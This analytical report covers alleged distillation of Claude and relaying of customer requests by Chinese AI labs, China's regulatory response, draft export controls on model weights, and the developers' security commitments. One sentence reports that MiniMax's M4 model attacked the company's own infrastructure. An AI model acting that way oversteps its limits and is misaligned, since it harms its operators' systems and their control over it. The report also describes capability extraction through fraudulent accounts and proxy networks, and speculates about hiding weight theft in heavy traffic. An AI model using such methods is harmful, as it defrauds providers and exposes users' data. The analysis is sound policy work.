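In ordinary distillation, the developer's own staff or software write the prompts, so Anthropic may have a grievance, but no customer loses any privacy. Anthropic's first allegations, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), were all about distillation and did not mention customers' requests being diverted to Claude. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

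The September totals are much larger. The daily averages below come from dividing each total by the length of its period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day | Customer data allegedly sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million | None described |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 | Live requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Live requests |
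| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | None described |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Stored conversations |

Anthropic labels all these totals as distillation, so they do not show how many customer requests the companies diverted. It gives a separate figure for those only once, for a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 30,000 a day, or roughly an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic, assuming the total includes these requests and the ten days were typical. The number of people affected could be far smaller than 300,000, since one person using a coding harness can generate hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Anthropic gives no such figure for DeepSeek.

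In its case descriptions, Anthropic accuses only DeepSeek and Moonshot of serving Claude's answers to customers, although Stan (2026) writes in the news article *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that all seven companies in the report had relayed customer requests through Claude. The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' conversations and ran them through Claude afterwards, which would expose the customers just as much. MiniMax and SenseTime allegedly collected or bought other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic mentions no customer data in its accounts of Alibaba and Zhipu.

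### What the requests contained

A Moonshot user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance records about one individual and asked what they thought was Kimi whether that individual was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another Kimi user, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, revealed code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies.

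DeepSeek allegedly relayed a Chinese technology company's internal documents, including the full specifications and strategic aims of the company's main AI programme. It also relayed requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city police force, including a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records. In a third case, from outside China, an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

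The report's overview also says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent conversations in at least a dozen languages to Claude, and that these contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. But its detailed account of Xiaomi gives the same figures for Xiaomi's customers alone, so the figures are poor evidence about the other two companies.

Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers, though it calls the relay silent and says the state-owned company's engineer had no way of knowing about it. A vague contract clause about "third-party processors" would not have made clear to customers that their police records were going to an American company.

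Anthropic may not have been the only outsider to receive the data. It says proxy operators often save the exchanges they carry and sell them to other developers. If that happened here, a reseller who makes a living from fraudulent accounts also has the engineer's credentials, which seems a more immediate danger than Anthropic having them in its logs.

### The Chinese inquiry

On 22 September The Information reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC, China's internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. One of its reporters, Jing Yang, wrote that the regulator had summoned all seven companies but "quickly zeroed in" on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. According to Stan, regulators had questioned staff at both companies and had not decided on any penalty.

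The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), adds that CAC officials visited both companies' offices and spoke to executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. The officials were worried that military, police and corporate data had become visible to the American side. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports that officials are also asking how the data reached Claude and whether the companies broke China's rules on sending data abroad. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, reports that other Chinese AI companies have begun their own audits.

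The later articles largely repeat The Information's anonymous sources, so these accounts are not independent. No outcome of the inquiry is publicly known as of early December 2026. The CAC may still be investigating, or it may have settled the matter privately. It can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI is known to have had to withdraw one over this.

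The CAC did not concentrate on Alibaba, although Alibaba allegedly ran a campaign more than six times the size of Moonshot's. The officials therefore seem to have cared much more about Chinese data going abroad than about Chinese companies obtaining Claude's answers.

The Chinese government has publicly addressed only the claims of distillation. After American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with a short commentary, points out that the ministry denied the practice while calling it widespread in both countries. On 9 September a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, asked the United States not to smear China with false accusations.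 She spoke the day before Anthropic published its report, so she was not denying the relay.

Openly punishing DeepSeek for sending police data to Claude would be awkward for Beijing, because the CAC would have to confirm part of an American company's accusation shortly after two ministries dismissed similar ones. That may be one reason for the silence since September, though a few months is not very long for an investigation of this kind.

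### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic owns the servers that received the requests, so its investigators could read any working password or list of cameras in Chengdu that a request contained. In this respect, the claim about customer data is firmer than the large totals of exchanges, which required Anthropic to guess the senders' purpose. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, carefully described the exchanges in the February count as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

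It is harder to establish who sent the requests, because a main purpose of proxy services is to hide the sender. In February Anthropic said that it had matched IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and the infrastructure behind them, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. It said the details attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The September report again claims "high confidence" but explains less. It describes looking for irregular patterns that reveal a proxy network and then working out which organisation is using it. For some other cases, such as a network of fake dating apps, the report lists domains and network addresses that outsiders can check, but it lists none for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

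Another possible explanation is that a dishonest reseller sold access to "Kimi" but supplied Claude through stolen accounts, then sold the saved conversations to Moonshot. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought roughly this kind of conversation from data vendors. The customers of a proxy network can also be hard to tell apart. Anthropic found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A dishonest reseller seems less likely in DeepSeek's case, because Anthropic describes how DeepSeek's own software picked out the requests. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but the relayed requests may have carried DeepSeek's tags, or DeepSeek's engineers may have used Claude to write the code.

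Anthropic's servers also cannot record what appeared on a customer's screen, but its logs could probably show whether the customer saw Claude's answers, because a language-model service normally receives the whole conversation again with each new message. If a customer's second message responds to something Claude wrote in its first answer, the customer must have seen that answer. With a coding harness, the next request would also include the results of the commands Claude had chosen. Anthropic has not said whether it used this test. Publishing an example with the private details removed would make the accusation much more convincing.

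Anthropic has a clear interest in making these accusations. It competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot, presents itself as their victim, and campaigns for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* noted that the accusations and this argument came together. Many readers were unsympathetic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators pointing to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit. It also mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. These disputes have little bearing on whether Anthropic's server logs are accurate, though they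 are a fair reason to question its complaints about copying.

Others have made similar claims about distillation. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had extracted capabilities from American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies may have got some of this information from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their advisory may not be fully independent. It also supports the relay claim only indirectly, since a company can distil Claude without involving its own customers.

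DeepSeek's and Moonshot's silence is weak evidence either way, because a guilty company would have nothing helpful to say and an innocent one under investigation by its regulator might have been told to keep quiet. The CAC has probably learned more than anyone outside the companies, because it can question the engineers and ask to see the software that routes requests. A published finding from the CAC would be strong evidence, especially if it supported an American accusation.

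### Control over what leaves the company

If the allegation is correct, someone at each company changed a live service so that it sent customers' text to a foreign competitor. Management may have approved the change, in which case security staff had no intrusion to detect and could have prevented the transfer only with the authority to overrule a product decision. Or a research team may have acted alone, which would mean that about 30,000 customer requests a day went from Moonshot's systems to outside accounts for ten days without anyone stopping them.

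Ordinary controls could have limited the damage in both cases. A company can allow the machines that handle customer data to connect only to approved addresses, and it can scan outgoing text for passwords and ID numbers. Working credentials from customers of both companies reached Anthropic, so either nobody scanned this traffic or the scan missed them.

South Korea's regulator had already warned DeepSeek, and the company had stopped sending users' prompts to a cloud provider in April 2025. The alleged relay to Claude was running fifteen months later. DeepSeek seems to have ended the first transfer without making it much harder for staff to start another.

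If Anthropic is right, the developers were also careless with their own secrets. Alibaba's staff allegedly used Claude for research on model architecture and to build training environments for its models. Zhipu allegedly used it to filter training data and write training tasks, and SenseTime to launch and monitor training runs. Such work puts unpublished code and plans into requests that a rival can read. In February Anthropic said that it had caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and had watched MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The Chinese government restricts engineers' travel to stop them talking to foreigners, but it might reasonably worry more about what they type into Claude. These allegations are probably the most direct public evidence that unreleased assets have left Chinese developers, though they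 concern code and research, and Anthropic does not report receiving any weights.

The relay is very weak evidence of how the companies protect their weights. Customers' requests have to pass through machines connected to the internet, but a developer can keep its unfinished checkpoints on offline storage. A manager willing to send customers' prompts to Claude to get better training data would have no similar reason to send Anthropic an unreleased model.

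However, the volume of traffic could help conceal the theft of a model. If DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges averaged 60 kilobytes each, they would total about 726 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights of R1. Staff used to seeing that much data go to proxy services in a fortnight would find it harder to notice a stolen model from the size of the transfer alone. A thief could take advantage of this only if the machines holding the checkpoints could send data out by the same route, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether they can.

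## Does Chinese law treat unreleased weights as a controlled technology?

Chinese law does not yet seem to require a licence for exporting the weights of a language model. A draft that two ministries published on 16 October 2026 would require one for the largest and most capable models, and in the meantime companies must register such exports with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). Both measures cover the export of models, and neither is known to include rules on how developers store them.

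### How the export catalogue works

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited part, and a company needs a licence to export one in the restricted part. Companies can export most other technology without a licence, although they have to file some paperwork.

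Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains that the catalogue covers know-how but generally not the goods companies make with it. A manufacturer might therefore need a licence to sell its method of making solar panels abroad, but not to sell the panels themselves. The distinction is less clear for language models. The weights are a product of training, but anyone who has them can also retrain the model and study its design, so transferring the weights also transfers some of the know-how.

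An ordinary licence takes two steps. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, which the ministries must decide on within 30 working days. Only once it has the letter may it begin serious negotiations with a foreign buyer. It then submits the signed contract and waits up to 15 working days for the licence. This procedure suits a factory selling a process to a single customer, but it makes little sense for a developer that wants to post model weights on Hugging Face, where there is no buyer to negotiate with.

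Beijing has used the catalogue to control software before. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added technology for recommending content to individual users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. The latest revision known to be in force dates from 15 July 2025. Under the notice, which Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department circulated, technologies with both civilian and military uses fall under China's separate export-control system. Officials might therefore be able to restrict a militarily useful model under that system, whether or not the new draft is adopted.

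### From closed meetings to a published draft

Observers have predicted a crackdown on Chinese open models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), but the developers kept publishing. Beijing had reasons to let them. China can't accumulate computing hardware as the United States does, and Cheung and Wang argue that it compensates by releasing models that developers around the world then improve.

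In June 2026 Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that MOFCOM led the talks and that the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. No regulation had been published at that stage, and there were only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars.

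Officials also reportedly considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national-security offence. The existing crime of passing trade secrets abroad may not apply if the developer guarded its information poorly, and a national-security offence could avoid that problem. It might also cover accidental leaks, depending on its wording. The October announcement contains no such offence, but this doesn't show that officials have dropped the idea, because only the national legislature, not ministries, can create crimes in China.

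The two ministries published their draft in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Of the 40, it would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to competing with Washington. The ministries revise the catalogue every few years, but adding 23 AI technologies at once, after months of private talks with the leading developers, looks like more than a routine update. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a more candid explanation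 from Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, who said that updating the list helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final version is known as of early December. A long wait would be normal, since the ministries took almost a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and more than six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) covered the list on the day it came out, but "implements" is accurate only for the registration duty.

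### Which models the draft would restrict

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the announcement's annex item by item, gives three tests for a restricted model. A model is restricted if it meets any one of them.

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

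The compute test is less strict than it looks, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, and the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token. Researchers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

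6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 12% of the 10²⁶ threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is also below the second limit, so it would not need a licence under either size test. It would still need one if it ranked in the top ten.

Some models exceed the draft's parameter limit. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), but Moonshot published its weights in July, before the draft came out. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion, and Alibaba has not published its weights, so it is probably the clearest known case of unreleased weights that the draft would restrict. That conclusion comes from comparing its parameter count with the limit, because the ministry has not named any models,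 as Token Runner notes.

The top-ten test is the hardest to apply to an unreleased model, because public leaderboards don't rank checkpoints that only the developer has tested. Read literally, the test would miss a small but highly capable unreleased model. The ministries are unlikely to want that, and they could ask the developer to run the evaluations itself. They would still need to decide which evaluations count and how to treat a model that ranks eighth on one and thirtieth on another. As with DeepSeek's risk tiers, a model's position can also fall when competitors release better ones, so a developer may be able to avoid applying for a licence by waiting until its model drops out of the top ten.

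Unfinished checkpoints are a problem for the compute test too. If a developer plans a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and saves a checkpoint a third of the way through, that checkpoint has used only half of the threshold amount, although the finished model would exceed it. The parameter test does not have this problem, because a model normally has the same number of parameters throughout training.

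The draft would restrict some unreleased assets other than weights. It covers the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, so a developer's software for training on a very large cluster might need a licence even if the resulting model did not. It also covers advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools. The restricted list also includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model that is good at finding vulnerabilities might fall under that item regardless of its size, but it isn't clear that the ministries intend this.

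The prohibited part is narrower. It includes AI that generates malicious code, and large models that are trained on China's core data (the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law) and offered as a service. According to Global Times, it also includes agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work. An ordinary commercial model would probably fall outside the prohibited part, unless its developer had trained it on data that officials classed as core.

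### Publishing a model, renting it out and handing it over

A MOFCOM spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Someone in Berlin who sends a question to a model in Hangzhou receives an answer but not the model, so the developer would need no licence. The table below applies this explanation to a model that meets one of the three tests.

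| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As a download of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By the first open release of its weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
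| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

The exemption for lightweight versions doesn't fit the principle very well, since their weights end up on a phone or laptop in another country. Officials may think that a model small enough to run on those devices isn't worth controlling.

The body of Announcement No. 48 excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but it mentions automatic licences only for some medical technology. The spokesperson, however, said that automatic licences and similar measures apply to open-sourcing AI technology, so that a company could export almost as soon as it filed. The same treatment covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards.

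The wording is weaker for a restricted model that a company installs abroad. The spokesperson said only that automatic licences "may" apply where the risk is fairly controllable, such as on the company's own overseas cloud. Installing Qwen4-Max on a foreign bank's own machines would not clearly qualify, so Alibaba would probably have to go through the ordinary procedure.

Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor of Qwen4-Max, also has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba offered a preview through its cloud in July 2026, while the weights were still private, according to NetEase's *阿里放出2.4万亿参数模型* (2026). It published the weights in August. If the draft had been in force, Alibaba could have sold the cloud service to foreigners without a licence, but it would have needed an automatic licence to publish the weights. The controls would no longer have covered the weights once they were published.

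Even with an automatic licence, the developer has to file before it publishes, so MOFCOM hears about the release before the public does. The ministry could presumably also stop granting these licences automatically if it became worried about a particular model. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

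### The registration duty already in force

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on MOFCOM's website before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad or licenses it for use there. It also applies when a foreign entity becomes the technology's owner or actual controller. MOFCOM can add further cases by notice.

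The company has to state the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. It isn't obvious how a developer should provide these details for a free file that anyone in the world may download.

Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. The announcement gives MOFCOM no grounds for refusing to register an export. As worded, it requires only registration for now, even for technologies in the prohibited part of the draft, although other laws might still block their export.

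DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week for the open release and overseas licensing of their models. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) attributes this to a 22 October report by a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) overstates the registration by calling it an approval, but correctly adds that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

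MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The notice covers several models the company had recently released and others it expected to release, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). This is strong evidence, because a listed company can face serious penalties for misleading the exchange. The evidence for DeepSeek is a little weaker because it comes from the CCTV-affiliated account, though that account had no obvious reason to invent it.

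The notice shows that a developer can register a model before releasing it. A government database therefore probably holds some details of unreleased Chinese models, such as what they are for and who is expected to receive them. These details would be useful to a competitor, though far less valuable than the weights. Yicai's report of the notice names no models, so it is unclear whether the registered models included M4, which MiniMax launched six weeks later.

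Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not known to have made similar announcements. They may have registered without announcing it, or may have had nothing to register. Alibaba's open release of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December probably didn't need registration, because the model's 35 billion parameters put it far below the size limit and it is unlikely to be in the global top ten.

### Buying the whole company

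A foreign company can also obtain unreleased models and code legally by buying the business that owns them. Meta tried this with Manus, the start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, agreeing in December 2025 to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and Beijing later ordered the companies to undo the acquisition.

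The export catalogue did not list advanced AI agents at the time. Announcement No. 48 would add them, and its registration duty already covers a change to foreign ownership or control. A start-up that now tried to follow Manus might have to register before moving to Singapore if its agent met the draft's thresholds, because the move itself could transfer Chinese technology to a foreign entity. MOFCOM would then learn of the plan while the engineers and their code were still in China, whereas in the Manus case Beijing had to reverse a sale after the company had left.

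Control over the sale of a developer protects its secrets from a wealthy buyer, who would otherwise get the weights, the code and the people who understand them. It doesn't prevent someone from paying an employee for a copy of the weights.

### Controlling exports without securing the weights

Export licensing works only on companies that are willing to apply to MOFCOM for a licence, and someone who steals a checkpoint won't apply. If the thief sells it to a company in Shanghai, the model hasn't left China, so the export catalogue doesn't apply.

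The rules also barely cover a developer that loses a model through carelessness. China's technology-trade regulations define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, which doesn't include a break-in. If Alibaba left the weights of Qwen4-Max on an open server and a hacker in another country copied them, Alibaba might well have broken its general duties under China's data laws, but it probably wouldn't have exported anything in the legal sense.

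The draft could still improve security indirectly. To comply, a company has to know which of its models and code the ministries would restrict, and who can reach them from abroad. Its lawyers have a reason to ask for tighter limits on remote access from abroad, which might count as an unlicensed export. An engineer who sold a restricted model to a foreign buyer would violate the export rules as well as trade-secret law, and could face an exit ban. These deterrents are useful but matter less for access inside China, where the developers do most of their work.

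Export controls can include rules on storage. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft. It also set security conditions for some of the companies that would hold such weights abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. The main text of Announcement No. 48 has no equivalent security conditions.

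No other known Chinese provision sets a security standard specifically for model weights, such as rules on how a developer must encrypt them, how many employees may read them or whether the machines that hold them may connect to the internet. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, lists the theft of a model's parameters among its risks, but it is not binding. MOFCOM might attach security conditions to individual export licences, for example by asking how a company protects its data centre in Singapore before deciding that the risk there is controllable. Such conditions would not apply to a model that stays on its developer's servers in China, because it needs no export licence.

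## What have the companies themselves disclosed or promised about security?

No known Chinese rule sets a security standard for model weights, so each developer decides how to guard its own. Outsiders know little beyond what the developers publish. DeepSeek's privacy policy has one general paragraph about protecting personal data. Zhipu has described its defences at some length, but without mentioning weights. Several developers have also signed joint commitments, one of which, from a 2024 summit in Seoul, includes protecting unreleased models.

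### DeepSeek's privacy policy

In its privacy policy of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) promises "commercially reasonable technical, administrative, and physical security measures" for personal data and says it reviews them regularly. It doesn't name any of the measures, so a user can't tell whether DeepSeek encrypts stored chats or how many employees can read them. "Commercially reasonable" is a legal phrase for roughly what a sensible business would do, which leaves the company a lot of room. DeepSeek also says it isn't responsible if somebody gets around its security measures.

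The February 2025 version of DeepSeek's policy makes almost the same promise, although South Korea's regulator advised the company to strengthen its security between the two versions. The similar wording is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's security did not improve, because lawyers write privacy policies partly to limit liability, and a vague promise is harder to break than a specific one.

A privacy policy is also unlikely to include information about unreleased models. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on systemic risk is more relevant because it covers when to withhold a model's weights, but a thief could still steal a withheld model.

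### Zhipu's account of its defences

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in early 2026, and the stock exchange there requires companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. Zhipu's first such report, *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), covers 2025 and has a chapter on information security.

Zhipu says it follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving employees only the access their work requires. Staff need more than one proof of identity to log in, and managers at different levels approve their permissions. The company encrypts data in storage and in transit. It divides its network into segments so that an intruder who gets into one can't easily reach the rest. It monitors the network around the clock and runs regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

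In November 2025 Zhipu held drills for four situations: a data breach, tampering with key data, an outside intrusion into a database, and phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords. It listed the weaknesses it found and assigned people to follow up on the repairs, but it does not say what the weaknesses were.

These measures are sensible and would help protect unfinished models if Zhipu applies them to the machines that hold its checkpoints, but it doesn't say whether it does. The chapter is mostly about customers' information, and its rules for training data are meant to remove personal or illegal material, not to prevent theft. Zhipu also has a "Confidentiality Management System" but discloses only its name, so outsiders don't know what employees have to sign or how quickly they lose access when they resign.

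Some of the numbers are less impressive than the list of controls. Zhipu counted 32 attendances at three training sessions on data security and privacy in 2025, when it spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development. The sessions were mainly for the people who handle compliance in each business line, and Zhipu says it also trains staff across the company. It had 1,898 suppliers and can blacklist any that leak information, but this penalty comes only after a leak.

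Zhipu also states that it had no data breaches or cybersecurity incidents in 2025. This is hard to take literally from a prominent AI company, because most security teams would count a single successful phishing email as an incident. Zhipu probably means it had no serious incidents. The claim deserves some weight because Zhipu is a listed company, but it can only report breaches it has noticed.

Less detail is known about Alibaba. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies, credits Alibaba with safety work at two levels, in the Qwen team and in the group's security team. MiniMax's admission that its M4 model attacked the company's own infrastructure is probably the most specific disclosure by any of the five developers about a weakness in its internal defences.

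### What a certificate covers

Zhipu holds several certificates. The best known is for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Alibaba's cloud division has long advertised the same certificate, as most large cloud providers do, because business customers ask for it. A company usually gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in four steps.

1. It decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover.
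2. It lists the risks to the information in those parts and decides what to do about each one. Managers may formally accept a risk and leave it alone.
3. It compares its controls with a standard list, which includes access control, encryption and incident response, and justifies anything it leaves out.
4. An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The auditor returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years.

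The auditor checks that the company has a system for managing risk and follows it, which makes mistakes like DeepSeek's open database less likely. But the auditor doesn't normally try to break in, and the certificate doesn't show how strong an attacker the defences could stop. A certificate can also cover only some of a company's systems. A developer could certify the platform that serves its customers and leave out the cluster where it trains new models. Zhipu doesn't say in its report what its certificate covers.

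Zhipu also lists its certificate under the 2013 edition of the standard, which a new edition replaced in 2022. Certificates under the old edition stopped being valid after 31 October 2025, but Zhipu's board approved the report in March 2026. Zhipu may have renewed its certificate and still printed the old name, but anyone relying on it should ask to see the current one.

The other certificates are even less relevant to weights. ISO/IEC 27701 covers managing personal information, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers managing AI systems in general. Zhipu also reached level 2 of 5 in DCMM, a Chinese scheme that grades how well a company manages its data, with security as one of eight areas.

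### The promise made in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. The measures they promised include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", as the Future of Life Institute quotes the text.

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the time, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more Chinese companies to the list in February 2025, apparently including MiniMax. There is no public evidence that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot signed.

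The signatories were expected to share their frameworks before a summit in Paris that month. More than a year later, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published one yet. It may still have the controls it promised, but without the framework, outsiders can't tell what it means by "robust".

### The Chinese commitments

More of the developers signed a Chinese pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The 17 original signatories in December 2024 included Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot was not among them, though it may have joined later.

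Two of the six commitments concern information security. In one, the companies promise to "encrypt operational data and enforce access controls" to protect business secrets, users' privacy and the files users upload. In the other, they promise regular penetration tests and an incident response plan with clear responsibilities. Neither mentions model weights. The first is about operational data, which mostly means the information that passes through a company's service, although a generous reader could count weights as business secrets.

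The pledge sets no deadline or penalty, and signing it guarantees little. Within two months of DeepSeek's signing, Wiz found an open, unencrypted database belonging to the company. DeepSeek had either not begun to apply the commitment or had missed this system.

In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying out the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that drafted the pledge, counted 43 examples of good practice in these accounts, an average of between two and three per company for six commitments. It counted 22 signatories by January 2026. The academy said the industry could check in future whether the accounts are true.

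That same month, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, launched a successor, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It repeats the two security commitments almost word for word and adds material on international cooperation and the misuse of advanced AI. The announcement doesn't name the signatories, but the Future of Life Institute lists Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as having signed.

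| Commitment | Known signatories among the five | Mentions unreleased weights? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu, apparently MiniMax | Yes | None required |
| AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | No | Suggested for the future |
| CnAISDA, July 2025 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu | No | Planned |

Chinese institutions have also written longer, voluntary guides to managing AI risks. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends strict control and full tracing of how people use models, to prevent anyone from using advanced systems to build weapons of mass destruction. This addresses how models are used more than how they are stored. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is closer to the systems used by Western developers. It sets red lines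 that a model must not cross and yellow lines that give early warning, and it includes the security of the model itself among its safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is much more specific about theft. Developers that sign it must state which kinds of attacker their security is meant to stop. They must then protect unreleased weights against those attackers, including insiders, and have ways to check that the protection works. Outsiders could more easily recognise a failure to meet these requirements than a failure to keep a promise to enforce access controls.

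### What the outside grades measure

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 (C+). Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87 (both D-), and DeepSeek scored 0.47 (F). The index did not cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

None of the indicators measures how well a company protects its weights. The institute says it can't assess this because companies rarely disclose it. The indicators closest to information security are these:

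- Risk treatment covers a company's plans for reducing risks, including how it controls access to its models.
- User privacy covers how well a company protects user data from extraction, exposure or inappropriate use by its models.
- Bug bounties are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The indicator concerns flaws in a model's behaviour, so a reward for finding an open database might not count.
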